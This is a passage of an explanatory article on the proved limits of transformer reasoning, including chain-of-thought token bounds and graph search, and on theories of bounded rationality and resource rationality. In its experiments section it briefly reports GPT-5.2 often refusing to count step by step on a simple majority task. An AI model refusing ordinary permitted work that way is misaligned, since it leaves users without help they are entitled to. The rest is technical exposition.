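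A simpler explanation is that reasoning before answering gives the model far more computation. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of storing intermediate results. The model could also have seen the MMLU and ARC-Challenge questions in training, which would explain its high scores on direct answers and leave reasoning little to improve.

The results fit the idea behind the theorems but don't test them. Kurtulush labels the mathematics benchmarks "P-complete", meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. But complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, and GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps. A deep enough transformer might do all of those steps in one pass.

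### What the proofs assume

The theorem that erasing the written steps brings accuracy down to the ceiling or below needs no unproved assumption. The value of the ceiling often does:

| Limit | Unproved assumption | Input size at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| One layer can't reliably compose two functions | None | About 4,700 items, for a layer of Qwen-2.5-7B |
| $L$ layers can't do $L$ lookups in sequence | None | About $10^{1218}$ tokens, for two such layers |
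| A transformer with a fixed number of bits per number can only guess parity | None | Large, with no figure given |
| A log-precision transformer can only guess products in $A_5$ | $\mathrm{TC}^0\ne\mathrm{NC}^1$ | Large, with no figure given |
| No fixed number of layers can always tell whether a path connects two points in a network | $\mathrm{L}\ne\mathrm{NL}$, a conjecture about memory | Large, with no figure given |

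The appendix to He and colleagues' study uses a slightly stronger form of the fourth assumption than usual, so that the limit holds for every sufficiently large length and not just for infinitely many lengths.

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the third limit applies to real transformers in principle. But a fixed number of bits is enough to count accurately until the input becomes too long. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to compute parity in one pass, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy.

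Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, published in August, still list as an open question whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected this to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the same proof includes a new lower bound on the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates.

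Both tasks are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. For example, a fixed-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing every pair at once. So neither result separates $\mathrm{TC}^0$ from $\mathrm{NC}^1$, and the limit for $A_5$ still depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ.

All these limits also depend on what the protocol lets the model do. A model that can run code could write a short program that multiplies the whole sequence one element at a time. Writing enough intermediate steps can also lift the limits. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a log-precision transformer stays inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if the number of tokens it writes is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If that number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

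## Proved limits on short chains of reasoning

A transformer can exceed the limits of a single pass by writing a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before its answer. Each token requires another pass. If every correct method needs at least 500 tokens on inputs of a certain length, a model capped at 400 must get some of those inputs wrong. This is an upper bound on capability, but like the worst-case limits on a single pass, it may lower the highest possible score only slightly.

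Longer chains let transformers solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that log-precision transformers can solve some problems with about $n^{1.01}$ tokens, where $n$ is the length of the input, but not with any fixed multiple of $n$. The same holds for larger budgets and for any exponent above 1. The theorem doesn't give a practical example of such a problem, and it doesn't cover chains shorter than the input.

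Researchers have proved lower bounds on the tokens that particular problems need by using simplified models of a transformer, because running time alone rarely gives a useful bound. A pass over $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ operations, so if any algorithm for a problem takes at least $t(n)$ operations, a transformer needs at least about $t(n)/n^2$ tokens to solve it. But *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that for specific problems almost nobody has proved that $t(n)$ must grow faster than $n$.

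### Limiting what crosses a cut

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, introduced the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information can move between different parts of the input. Cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The system must produce its next token from three things:

- a summary of the prefix, at most $a$ bits long, which can't depend on the suffix
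- up to $b$ tokens from the prefix, which the system selects after seeing the suffix
- the whole suffix

The summary can't depend on the suffix because each position in a language model can use only the tokens up to that point. The system must give the right answer wherever the cut falls. The other assumptions favor the system, since each part has unlimited computing power and knows the exact position of every token.

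A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length. Finding the 17th item in a list is easy, because the system can select that one token. Parity is also easy, since one bit can record whether the prefix has an odd number of ones. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, known as the majority problem, is BAPO-hard. A summary that gives the number of ones is enough to solve it, but takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, which grows with the input length $n$.

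Real transformers don't obviously have this limit. An attention head that gives every position equal weight computes the average of the bits, and solving the majority problem only requires checking whether that average is above one half. Schnabel and colleagues accept that a transformer should be able to do this in principle. They hypothesize that trained language models can reliably pass only a small, constant amount of information across a cut, which they call the effective bandwidth. They don't know what causes this limit.

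### The proof for the majority problem

Suppose the summary is a single bit and the system can't select any tokens from the prefix. Consider the prefixes 111, 110 and 100. There are only two possible summaries, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least two of these prefixes must have the same summary.

If 111 and 110 have the same summary, the system must be wrong on one of them when the suffix is 001. The string 111001 has four ones out of six, a majority, but 110001 has only three. The system receives the same summary and suffix in both cases, so it gives the same answer. The suffix 001 also works for 111 and 100, and 011 works for 110 and 100. With $a$ bits there are $2^a$ summaries, and the same argument works with $2^a+1$ prefixes.

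Tomlinson and colleagues extend the proof to systems that can select tokens and write a chain:

1. Add padding to every prefix, with equal numbers of zeros and ones. Put it at the positions that the system ranks highest when it selects tokens. The padding is the same in every prefix, so the selected tokens don't help to tell the prefixes apart.
2. Let the system write a token. It has received the same information for both inputs, so it writes the same token for both.
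3. The new token joins the suffix and may lead the system to select different positions. Add enough padding to cover those positions too.
4. Repeat for every step of the chain. The system writes the same chain for both inputs and ends with the same answer, although the correct answers differ.

This argument works until the prefix has no room for more padding. Each reasoning step needs only a limited amount of padding, so a system with fixed bandwidth can avoid failing only if its chain of reasoning grows at least in proportion to the input's length.

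The proof also shows how the bound depends on bandwidth. It rules out every chain of fewer than $t$ tokens on inputs of length

$$n=2^{2a+2}\,b\,t+2^{a+1}+2$$

With a one-bit summary and one selected token, a 102-bit input requires at least 6 tokens. With a three-bit summary, the formula gives no bound at that length. With a ten-bit summary, the bound is only about one token for every 4 million bits of input. So although the required number of tokens grows linearly with input length, it can be tiny.

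### Three problems and a loophole

Tomlinson and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other problems. Triplet matching is the problem of deciding whether the last number in a list can be added to two earlier ones to give a multiple of a given number. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way connections. The table compares the number of tokens any method needs with the number used by the best method they constructed, ignoring constant factors.

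| Problem | Tokens needed | Best construction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n\log n$ |
| Triplet matching in a list of $n$ numbers | $n$ | $n$ |
| Reachability with $n$ points and $m$ connections | $m$ | $n^2$ |

For majority, the method writes the running count after every bit, using about $\log_2 n$ binary digits. A language model can usually write such a count as a single token, so the extra factor of $\log_2 n$ probably doesn't matter in practice. For triplet matching, the method takes each number in turn, writes down the partner it would need, and records whether that partner is in the list. The reachability method searches the graph and rewrites its list of points to visit after each move. The amount it writes matches the lower bound when most pairs of points are connected, but not when connections are sparse.

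Some BAPO-hard problems can be solved with a chain shorter than the input. Suppose each position in a list contains the number of another position, and the task is to start at the first and follow $k$ such pointers. Writing down each position reached takes $k$ tokens, however long the list is. For a list of 10,000 positions and 100 pointers to follow, 100 tokens are enough.

The original BAPO model has a loophole that makes such constructions too easy. A system can copy out its whole input and then solve any yes-or-no problem in one more step, even one that no computer program can solve. After the copying, any cut into prefix and suffix leaves a complete copy of the input on one side. Both sides have unlimited computing power, so the side with the copy can work out the answer. If that side is the prefix, its summary only has to contain the answer, which takes one bit.

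Tomlinson and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring that a system with the same bandwidth limits be able to compute the summary. All the constructions in the table meet this requirement. The lower bounds still hold, because a system can't do more under an extra restriction.

### How many tokens language models use

Schnabel and colleagues first tested the theory without chains of thought. Versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly did well on BAPO-easy problems, but on three hard ones none beat guessing at length 200. In a more practical test with hotel reviews, the models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

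Tomlinson and colleagues then measured how many reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used on majority, triplet matching and reachability. They tested input sizes of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 500 instances at each size, half with the answer yes. In the majority problems, the numbers of ones and zeros were as close as possible, so a 101-bit string had either 50 or 51 ones.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect on all three problems, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size 101, or more than 80 per input item, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

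GPT-5.2 could find the largest number in a list and check whether two strings were equal, both of which the theory classes as easy, almost perfectly without reasoning. When it could reason, its token use on these two problems leveled off. A third easy problem, finding the last even number in a list, took more tokens as the list grew, though far fewer than the hard problems.

To test smaller budgets, the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve the problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy lost at larger sizes, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even at size 101. On majority, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total, so its poor results there are weak evidence of how many tokens the problem needs.

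The growth in token use fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for constant bandwidth. A model that counts bits one at a time will use a linear number of tokens whether or not a shorter method exists. The 200-word results also show that GPT-5.2's internal reasoning was longer than necessary on two of the problems. The failures at 50 and 100 words are more relevant, but they come from one model and a few prompts, and a better prompt or further training might fix them.

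The inputs were also too short to distinguish constant bandwidth from bandwidth that grows slowly. A seven-bit summary can hold any count from 0 to 127, which is enough to solve the majority problem without a chain at every size tested. GPT-5.2's failures without reasoning suggest that it doesn't reliably use even seven bits, but they don't show whether its architecture or its training is the cause.

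He and colleagues found another case where performance under a token cap could be misleading. With at most 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B's accuracy at multiplying rearrangements of five objects fell from 62% for sequences of four rearrangements to 7.5% for sequences of twelve. The cap explains little of the failure on longer sequences, because none of the Qwen models got above 7.5% on sequences of more than eight even when they could finish their reasoning.

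### When each attention head reads one position

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the transformer in another way, by having each attention head read only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. This describes some heads in real language models fairly well, since they put nearly all their weight on a few positions.

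The proof sets a small share of the input symbols to values that the attention heads attend to. Each number inside the network then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols. Fixing those symbols as well determines the next token of the chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, repeating this step fixes every token in it, and therefore the answer, while most of the input can still vary.

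For some problems, part of the input can determine the answer. If the question is whether every bit is 1, a single 0 settles it. Parity depends on every bit, because changing any one of them changes the answer. A hard-attention transformer therefore needs a chain of reasoning at least proportional to the input's length to compute parity, and writing the running parity after each bit matches this bound.

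The same method gives these bounds, again ignoring constant factors:

| Problem | Tokens needed | Best construction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Multiplying two $N$-digit binary numbers | $N$ | $N\log N$ |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Reachability with $E$ connections and $V$ points | $E\log V$ | $E\log V$ |

For multiplication, the lower bound applies even to a single digit in the middle of the product. The construction uses a fast Fourier transform and is much shorter than the school method, which takes about $N^2$ steps. Amiri and colleagues also prove that filler dots can't replace a written chain for parity unless the number of dots grows faster than any power of the input length.

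The two theories give different results for parity, which needs no chain in the BAPO model but a long one under hard attention. Some other theoretical models of transformers can compute parity in one pass, according to Amiri and colleagues, but trained transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs without a chain. So the hard-attention bound doesn't hold for every kind of transformer, and a trained model may fail on a BAPO-easy problem.

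Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn much shorter chains for these problems. In their experiments, small transformers still learned parity on inputs of up to 500 bits when the chain included only about every third step. On the median problem, some training runs failed when the chain included only every second step.

He and colleagues tried the same thing with products of rearrangements, and models that skipped any of the running products did no better than guessing. Training probably failed, because a chain that skips every second product needs to combine only two new elements at each step, and models of the same depth had learned to track about 30 elements in a single pass.

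### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can run many short chains in parallel and take a vote, which is usually quicker than waiting for one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which voting over short chains can do much worse than one long chain. The model is given a graph made of two separate pieces with the same shape, a starting point and two possible destinations. It must decide which destination is in the same piece as the starting point, so a random guess is right half the time.

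Voting among chains of fixed length doesn't help on large graphs, even when the number of chains grows as a power of the graph's size. A fixed-depth circuit can run all the chains in parallel and count the votes, so the whole procedure is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. This result assumes that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ doesn't contain every problem that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. A single chain can solve the task by searching the graph if the chain's length grows as a power of the graph's size.

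For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simpler model in which each step reveals the neighbors of one point. If the graph is two separate paths of length $L$, $L-1$ steps are always enough. With $(L-2)/2$ steps or fewer, an attempt is right exactly half the time, so taking a majority vote over many attempts does not improve accuracy.

The exponential gap appears on a graph with a series of $d$ stages. At each stage, the search can take a short route of length $l$ or a long one of length $2l$, and it can't tell them apart in advance. It takes about $1.5l$ steps per stage on average:

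- A chain somewhat longer than $2ld$ steps almost always reaches the destination when $d$ is large.
- A chain somewhat shorter than $1.5ld$ reaches it only with unusual luck, and the chance shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The number of chains needed for a reliable vote therefore grows exponentially.

In this example, making the chain a bit more than a third longer can replace an exponential number of attempts. The proof assumes that the search starts at the given point and moves only to neighbors of points it has already seen. The researchers say they haven't proved that transformers can only search this way.

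Experiments tested the idea on four-layer transformers trained on five-stage graphs with added dead ends. Choosing randomly at the junctions would find the shortest route about once in 768 attempts. A model trained on shortest routes never produced a valid path, and one trained on longer routes did so 11% of the time. A third model, trained on complete searches that included wrong turns, always succeeded. For any fixed total number of tokens, fewer, longer chains worked better.

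Further training also lengthened the chains of a model that had learned from routes without the wrong turns. Four rounds of training on its own successful attempts raised its success rate on three-stage graphs from 21% to 92%. An evaluator who tested only the original model would have seen a failure that came largely from how it had learned to search.

Three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models showed a similar pattern on a smaller graph. They needed about 1,000 tokens per chain to do noticeably better than guessing, and they used much of that to describe a plan. Voting barely helped with shorter chains. Once the chains were long enough, spending extra tokens on more attempts helped more than lengthening each chain.

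This threshold may explain why other comparisons favor different methods. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on tasks with many dependent steps, voting among direct answers from Gemma 3 models gave only a small improvement, while chains of thought with the same number of tokens did much better. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it can't supply steps that every attempt is too short to include. By contrast, *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that for reasoning models whose single chains had stopped improving, spreading the same total budget over several chains worked better.

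The bounds also depend on the model passing information forward as ordinary tokens. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve reachability in $D$ steps if it feeds a list of numbers back into the network instead of choosing a token. Here $D is the greatest number of connections on any shortest path in the graph. The best known method that uses tokens and a fixed number of layers takes about $n^2$ steps for a graph with $n$ points. The list of numbers can represent many branches of the search at once, while a written chain has to follow them one at a time.

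## What theories of bounded rationality predict

Theories of bounded rationality describe how an agent uses a given amount of computation, or how it should, whereas the bounds described so far concern how much a system could achieve with it. The theories cover which options to examine, how long to think and when to stop. Four of them are precise enough for measurements to contradict them.

### Stopping at the first good enough option

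Simon proposed that people examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches an aspiration level, a rule now called satisficing. If the options are worth $v_1, v_2,\dots$ in the order a person examines them, and $r$ is the aspiration level, the search ends at option

$$T=\min\{i: v_i\ge r\}$$

This rule can even be optimal. Suppose each option costs $c$ to examine. It pays to continue as long as the next option's expected improvement on the best one so far exceeds $c$, so the best aspiration level solves

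$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-r,0)]=c$$

If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, the left side is $(100-r)^2/200$. The best aspiration level is 80 dollars when examining an option costs 2 dollars, and 60 when it costs 8. The number of options doesn't affect the best level.

Final choices alone rarely refute satisficing, because whatever a person picks may have been the first acceptable option they came across. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin therefore recorded provisional choices too. Students chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. They could change their selection at any time, and their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had an incentive to switch whenever they found a better option.

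Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, had worked out which sequences of provisional choices fit this kind of search. Each new selection must be worth at least as much as the last, and a satisficer stops early only after finding an option above a fixed level. Almost 70% of the 76 students met the first condition in more than 90% of their switches, and most students also followed the stopping rule. If they had checked every option and made arithmetic mistakes, they would have switched to worse options much more often.

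The experiment supports Simon's rule of thumb more than the theory that people set the rule optimally. The students satisficed, but their aspiration levels were apparently not optimal. Later selections were less and less likely to count toward payment, so an optimal searcher would have lowered the aspiration level over time. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. The students' aspiration levels also rose when the sums were more complex, although the formula gives a lower level when each option takes more effort to check.

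### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), ask which program a designer should put on a given machine. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be all the programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ the expected value of running program $l$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, each with its own probability. A bounded-optimal agent runs

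$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

This is the same kind of maximum as $A^*(M,B)$, taken over programs instead of protocols, with the machine's speed and memory as the budget. A personal computer can't play perfect chess under tournament rules, and a program that would eventually find the perfect move might take $10^{50}$ times too long. But a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must do best.

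Finding that program is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian start with a very simple machine. It has a fixed set of rules for choosing an action, where rule $i$ takes time $t_i$ and has average quality $q_i$. They prove what the best program is in three cases:

- If the deadline is known, run the highest-quality rule that finishes in time.
- If time has a constant cost $c$, run the rule with the largest $q_i-ct_i$.
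- If the deadline is unpredictable but the machine can act when it arrives, the best program may run several rules in order of increasing quality.

For example, suppose a quick rule takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.3, a slow one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds. The slow rule has a 50% chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected value is 0.25. The quick rule has an 80% chance, so its expected value is 0.24. Running the quick rule and then the slow one gives $0.5\times0.3+0.3\times0.5=0.30$, because the machine already has the quick rule's answer if the deadline interrupts the slow rule.

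Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, so the single network was not bounded-optimal. The proof of the sequence's optimality covers only programs built from the available networks, so a better network could still outperform it.

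### Programs that can stop at any time

An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever something interrupts it, and its answers tend to improve with time. Russell and Subramanian credit the idea to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's 1988 work on planning. The algorithm's performance profile gives the quality of its answer if the interruption comes at time $t$. For a sequence of rules, it is

$$Q(t)=\max\Big\{q_i:\sum_{j=1}^{i}t_j\le t\Big\}$$

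In the example above, the profile is zero for 2 seconds, 0.3 until 7 seconds and 0.5 after that.

Performance profiles are an older form of the capability curve. Each profile describes a single program, so every point on it is a lower bound on what the machine can do by that time. The profile never falls, because the program keeps the answer from the best rule it has finished. The program can identify that rule because each rule's average quality is known in advance, whereas the curves of McFadyen and colleagues rely on a grader to pick the best submission.

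Some programs must be given their deadline before they start and may return nothing if interrupted early. In 1991, Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein devised a way to use such programs when the deadline is unknown. The machine runs a version planned for 1 second, then one planned for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. To match a program planned for the true deadline $t$, it has to finish a version planned for at least $t$ seconds. The shortest such version takes less than $2t$ seconds, and all the runs up to and including it take less than $4t$ seconds in total. Running the machine four times as fast is therefore enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

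The same schedule could make token curves taken from long runs less misleading. After 4 million tokens, a run on this schedule would match one planned for 1 million, as long as versions planned for larger budgets do at least as well.

### Dividing a budget between two problems

An agent that knows its performance profile on several problems can work out how to divide its compute among them. Suppose it has 8 units of compute for two problems, and $b$ units give it a success probability of $1-0.5^b$ on the easier one and $1-0.8^b$ on the harder one. The table shows how much each additional unit raises these probabilities.

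| Unit | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 2nd | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 3rd | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| 4th | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| 5th | 0.031 | 0.082 |

The expected number of successes is the sum of the gains from each unit spent, so no division of the eight units can yield more than the sum of the eight largest gains. These are the first three for the easier problem and the first five for the harder one, and they add up to 1.547 expected successes. An equal split yields 1.528 because it replaces the harder problem's fifth gain, 0.082, with the easier problem's fourth, 0.063.

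The agent can find the best division by always spending the next unit where it gains most, that is, on the problem $i$ with the largest

$$\Delta_i=p_i(b_i+1)-p_i(b_i)$$

where $p_i(b_i)$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ with $b_i$ units. Because each problem's gains shrink, this rule picks out the largest gains in order. If the agent could divide its compute as finely as it liked, it would stop adjusting when the two curves had equal slopes, at about 3.2 and 4.8 units.

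The rule predicts that the division of effort will change with the budget. With 2 units, the agent should spend both on the easier problem, but with 8 it should spend most of them on the harder one. An agent that always divides its effort equally, or always favors harder problems, will break the rule at some budgets.

A rule that looks only one unit ahead fails when progress requires a minimum amount of computation. Suppose the harder problem had no chance of success with 4 units or fewer and a 90% chance with 5. The rule would assign all 8 units to the easier problem, for 0.996 expected successes. Spending 5 units on the harder problem and 3 on the easier one would give 1.775. Real tasks can have such thresholds, as the graph problem of Mirtaheri and colleagues did for language models.

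### When another computation is worth its cost

If the agent faces a penalty for each unit of compute instead of a fixed limit, it also has to decide when to stop. With a penalty of 0.1 successes per unit, the agent in the table should use three units on the easier problem and four on the harder one, because every further unit gains less than 0.1.

This is an example of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. Let $U(a)$ be the expected value of action $a$ before the computation $c$, and $U_c(a)$ its expected value afterward. Then

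$$\text{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U_c(a)\big]-\max_a U(a)-\text{cost}(c)$$

The agent should continue as long as some computation has a positive value.

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. Without further thought, A is better, since B is worth 9 on average. A computation that reveals B's value lets the agent choose B when it is worth 14, which raises the expected result to 12. The computation is worth doing if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 2. If B could be worth only 4 or 9, the same computation would be worthless, because the agent would choose A either way. The theory predicts that an agent will not use resources to get information that can't change its decision. An agent contradicts the theory if it regularly seeks such information, or if it stops when a further computation would gain more than the resources it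 uses are worth.

As the threshold example shows, the calculation must also include the value of later computations that the next one makes possible. This can take a great deal of computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem, and that the choosing takes time too. A bounded-optimal program may therefore use a crude stopping rule that makes the wrong choice in some cases, if the extra time needed for a more careful rule would outweigh its benefit.

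The same principle can serve as a training reward for language models. Oh and Gobet describe a method called Rational Metareasoning, which scores a chain of thought $z$, written in response to question $x$ with correct answer $y$, as

$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, $l(z)$ is the chain's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. If $\gamma$ is 0.001, a 1,000-token chain that raises the probability from 20% to 80% gets a reward of $\ln 4-1$, or about 0.39. On an easy question, raising the probability from 90% to 99% adds only $\ln 1.1$ to the reward, so the penalty exceeds the gain if the chain is longer than 95 tokens. Models trained with this reward wrote longer chains for harder problems.

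### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They define the best mental strategy, or heuristic, as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of using it. In simplified form,

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_B$ is the set of heuristics that the brain can carry out. They start from the best program for a whole lifetime and split that lifetime into separate decisions. Time and mental effort spent on one decision are unavailable for later ones, which is why they appear as a cost.

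Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people don't have to do this calculation themselves, because evolution and learning have usually already found a good heuristic for them to follow. The theory therefore concerns average performance over the situations a heuristic is for, and a few cases of overthinking or haste don't refute it.

Researchers who use the method go through five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the mind is solving.
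2. Assume which operations it has available and what they cost.
3. Derive the heuristic that makes the best trade-off between results and costs.
4. Compare its predictions with behavior.
5. If they don't match, revise the assumptions and try again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

One such model concerns quick visual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right. A person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold makes the answers more accurate but slower. Researchers have calculated the threshold that earns the most reward per second. People tend to gather more evidence than that, which is suboptimal if they are trying to maximize reward per second.

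### Which bound each test needs

The theories differ in how much an evaluator must know about what the agent could have done instead.

| Theory | What would refute it | What confirming it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Stopping early below the aspiration level, or searching on after reaching it | Records of the search, but no bound on capability |
| Bounded optimality | One program that does better on the same machine | An upper bound for every program, equal to the agent's score |
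| Value of computation | A choice to continue or stop that had a higher expected value, after costs, than the agent's | An upper bound on the value of every available computation |
| Resource rationality | One feasible heuristic with higher utility after costs | An upper bound for every feasible heuristic |

A lower bound on what was possible is enough to refute any of the last three theories. On programming tasks, a single answer did better than the judging protocol of Yang and colleagues, so by that standard the protocol was not the best use of its budget.

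Researchers can confirm these predictions where the upper and lower bounds meet, as they do for sorting ten numbers with 22 comparisons. The bounds are usually much further apart. In the worked example at the start, they were 0.52 and 0.90, so the model's performance could have been anywhere from 58% to 100% of the best that any protocol allowed.

It is easier to confirm that an agent divides its compute well than that it is bounded-optimal. In the example, an evaluator can measure the two success curves and check that 3 and 5 units is the best division. But if a better method raised the chance of solving the harder problem to $1-0.7^b$, the best division would still be 3 and 5, while the expected number of successes would rise from 1.547 to 1.707. The original agent would then not be bounded-optimal, even though it divided its compute in the best way.

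Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on sufficiently complex problems, its worst-case performance on a machine $k$ times as fast is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. This standard ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does, which makes proofs easier. But if $k$ can be any number, no finite set of measurements can show that a program fails to meet it. An evaluator would have to fix $k$ first, for example at four, the factor that the doubling schedule requires.

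Both standards also depend on which environments the agent faces. The computer scientist Sanmay Das notes that it is often unclear which problems an agent should expect to face, and that finding a provably bounded-optimal program is typically intractable even when the problems are known. A model that looks wasteful on one benchmark might use its compute well across the whole range of tasks its developers trained it for.

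### Whether a cost function can excuse anything

Resource rationality has a more serious problem if researchers can choose the penalties in their model after seeing the behavior. A theorist can then make any heuristic a person uses look optimal by giving it no penalty and giving every alternative a large one. In the visual judgments, for example, the theorist could say that people gather extra evidence because they find mistakes unpleasant.

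In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the approach doesn't limit what counts as a constraint. Studies of decision-making treat time as the constraint, studies of memory use storage, and studies of language use communication. They warn that this could lead to "just-so" theorizing, and propose one constraint for every domain, a limit on how much information a mental process can transmit. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, likewise treats attention as a limited resource that people allocate optimally.

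Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits really are different from each other, such as a shortage of time and a small working memory. They say researchers must base the constraints they assume on evidence or test them, and they accept that their method can't prove people are resource-rational. They describe optimality as an assumption that helps researchers find good models of the mind, which is a much weaker claim than saying people think optimally.

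That defense works for the method, but a test of the theory needs costs that the researcher can't adjust afterward, for example because they were measured or set in advance. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say that a useful theory of decisions should apply to new situations, which lists of separate heuristics do poorly. To meet this standard, a researcher could estimate a cost on one task and use it to predict behavior on another, rather than refitting it for each task.

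Another way is to look for choices that no single cost function could explain. Suppose an agent uses strategy $h_1$ on task 1 and $h_2$ on task 2, and each strategy has the same unknown cost $K$ on both tasks. If both choices are optimal, then

$$u_1(h_1)-K(h_1)\ge u_1(h_2)-K(h_2)$$

$$u_2(h_2)-K(h_2)\ge u_2(h_1)-K(h_1)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the costs:

$$u_1(h_1)+u_2(h_2)\ge u_1(h_2)+u_2(h_1)$$

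Swapping the two strategies must therefore not raise the total, whatever the costs are.

Suppose a student spends one minute on each algebra question and gets 60% right, but would get 90% right with five minutes. On each geometry question, the student spends five minutes and gets 70% right, but would get 60% right with one. Each choice can be optimal on its own, the algebra choice if a minute is worth more than 7.5 percentage points of accuracy and the geometry choice if it is worth less than 2.5. Together they fail the test, because swapping the times would raise the sum of the two accuracies from 130 points to 150 without using more time.

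A theorist could still defend the student as rational by saying that a minute of algebra is more tiring than a minute of geometry. This defense is harder to make for a language model, because an evaluator can count the tokens or operations used on each task. But a token count doesn't show how many tokens a correct answer is worth. Unless the evaluator states that trade-off in the prompt or the developer builds it into the training reward, a model that stops early on every task could be using too little computation or could be acting as if each token counted heavily against it.

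## Testing whether trained networks learn as if learning were costly

Developers train a neural network with a loss function that sets a penalty for each possible mistake, so an evaluator knows what a correct answer is worth. Economists have used this to test whether neural networks fit rational inattention, the theory that an agent weighs the cost of acquiring information against the better decisions it allows.

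### Paying for information, or having a fixed capacity

An agent in this theory first chooses what to learn and then acts on what it has learned. If $Q$ describes what the agent learns, it chooses the $Q$ with the largest

$$G(Q)-K(Q)$$

where $G(Q)$ is the expected payoff from using the information as well as possible and $K(Q)$ is its cost. As with resource rationality, a theorist who may choose any cost function can excuse a great deal, so the test has to come from comparing several decisions.

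Christopher A. Sims, the economist who introduced the theory, measured information in bits. If state $\omega$ has probability $\mu(\omega)$, and the agent takes action $a$ in that state with overall frequency $P(a,\omega)$, its choices carry

$$I=\sum_{a,\omega}P(a,\omega)\log_2\frac{P(a,\omega)}{P(a)\,\mu(\omega)}$$

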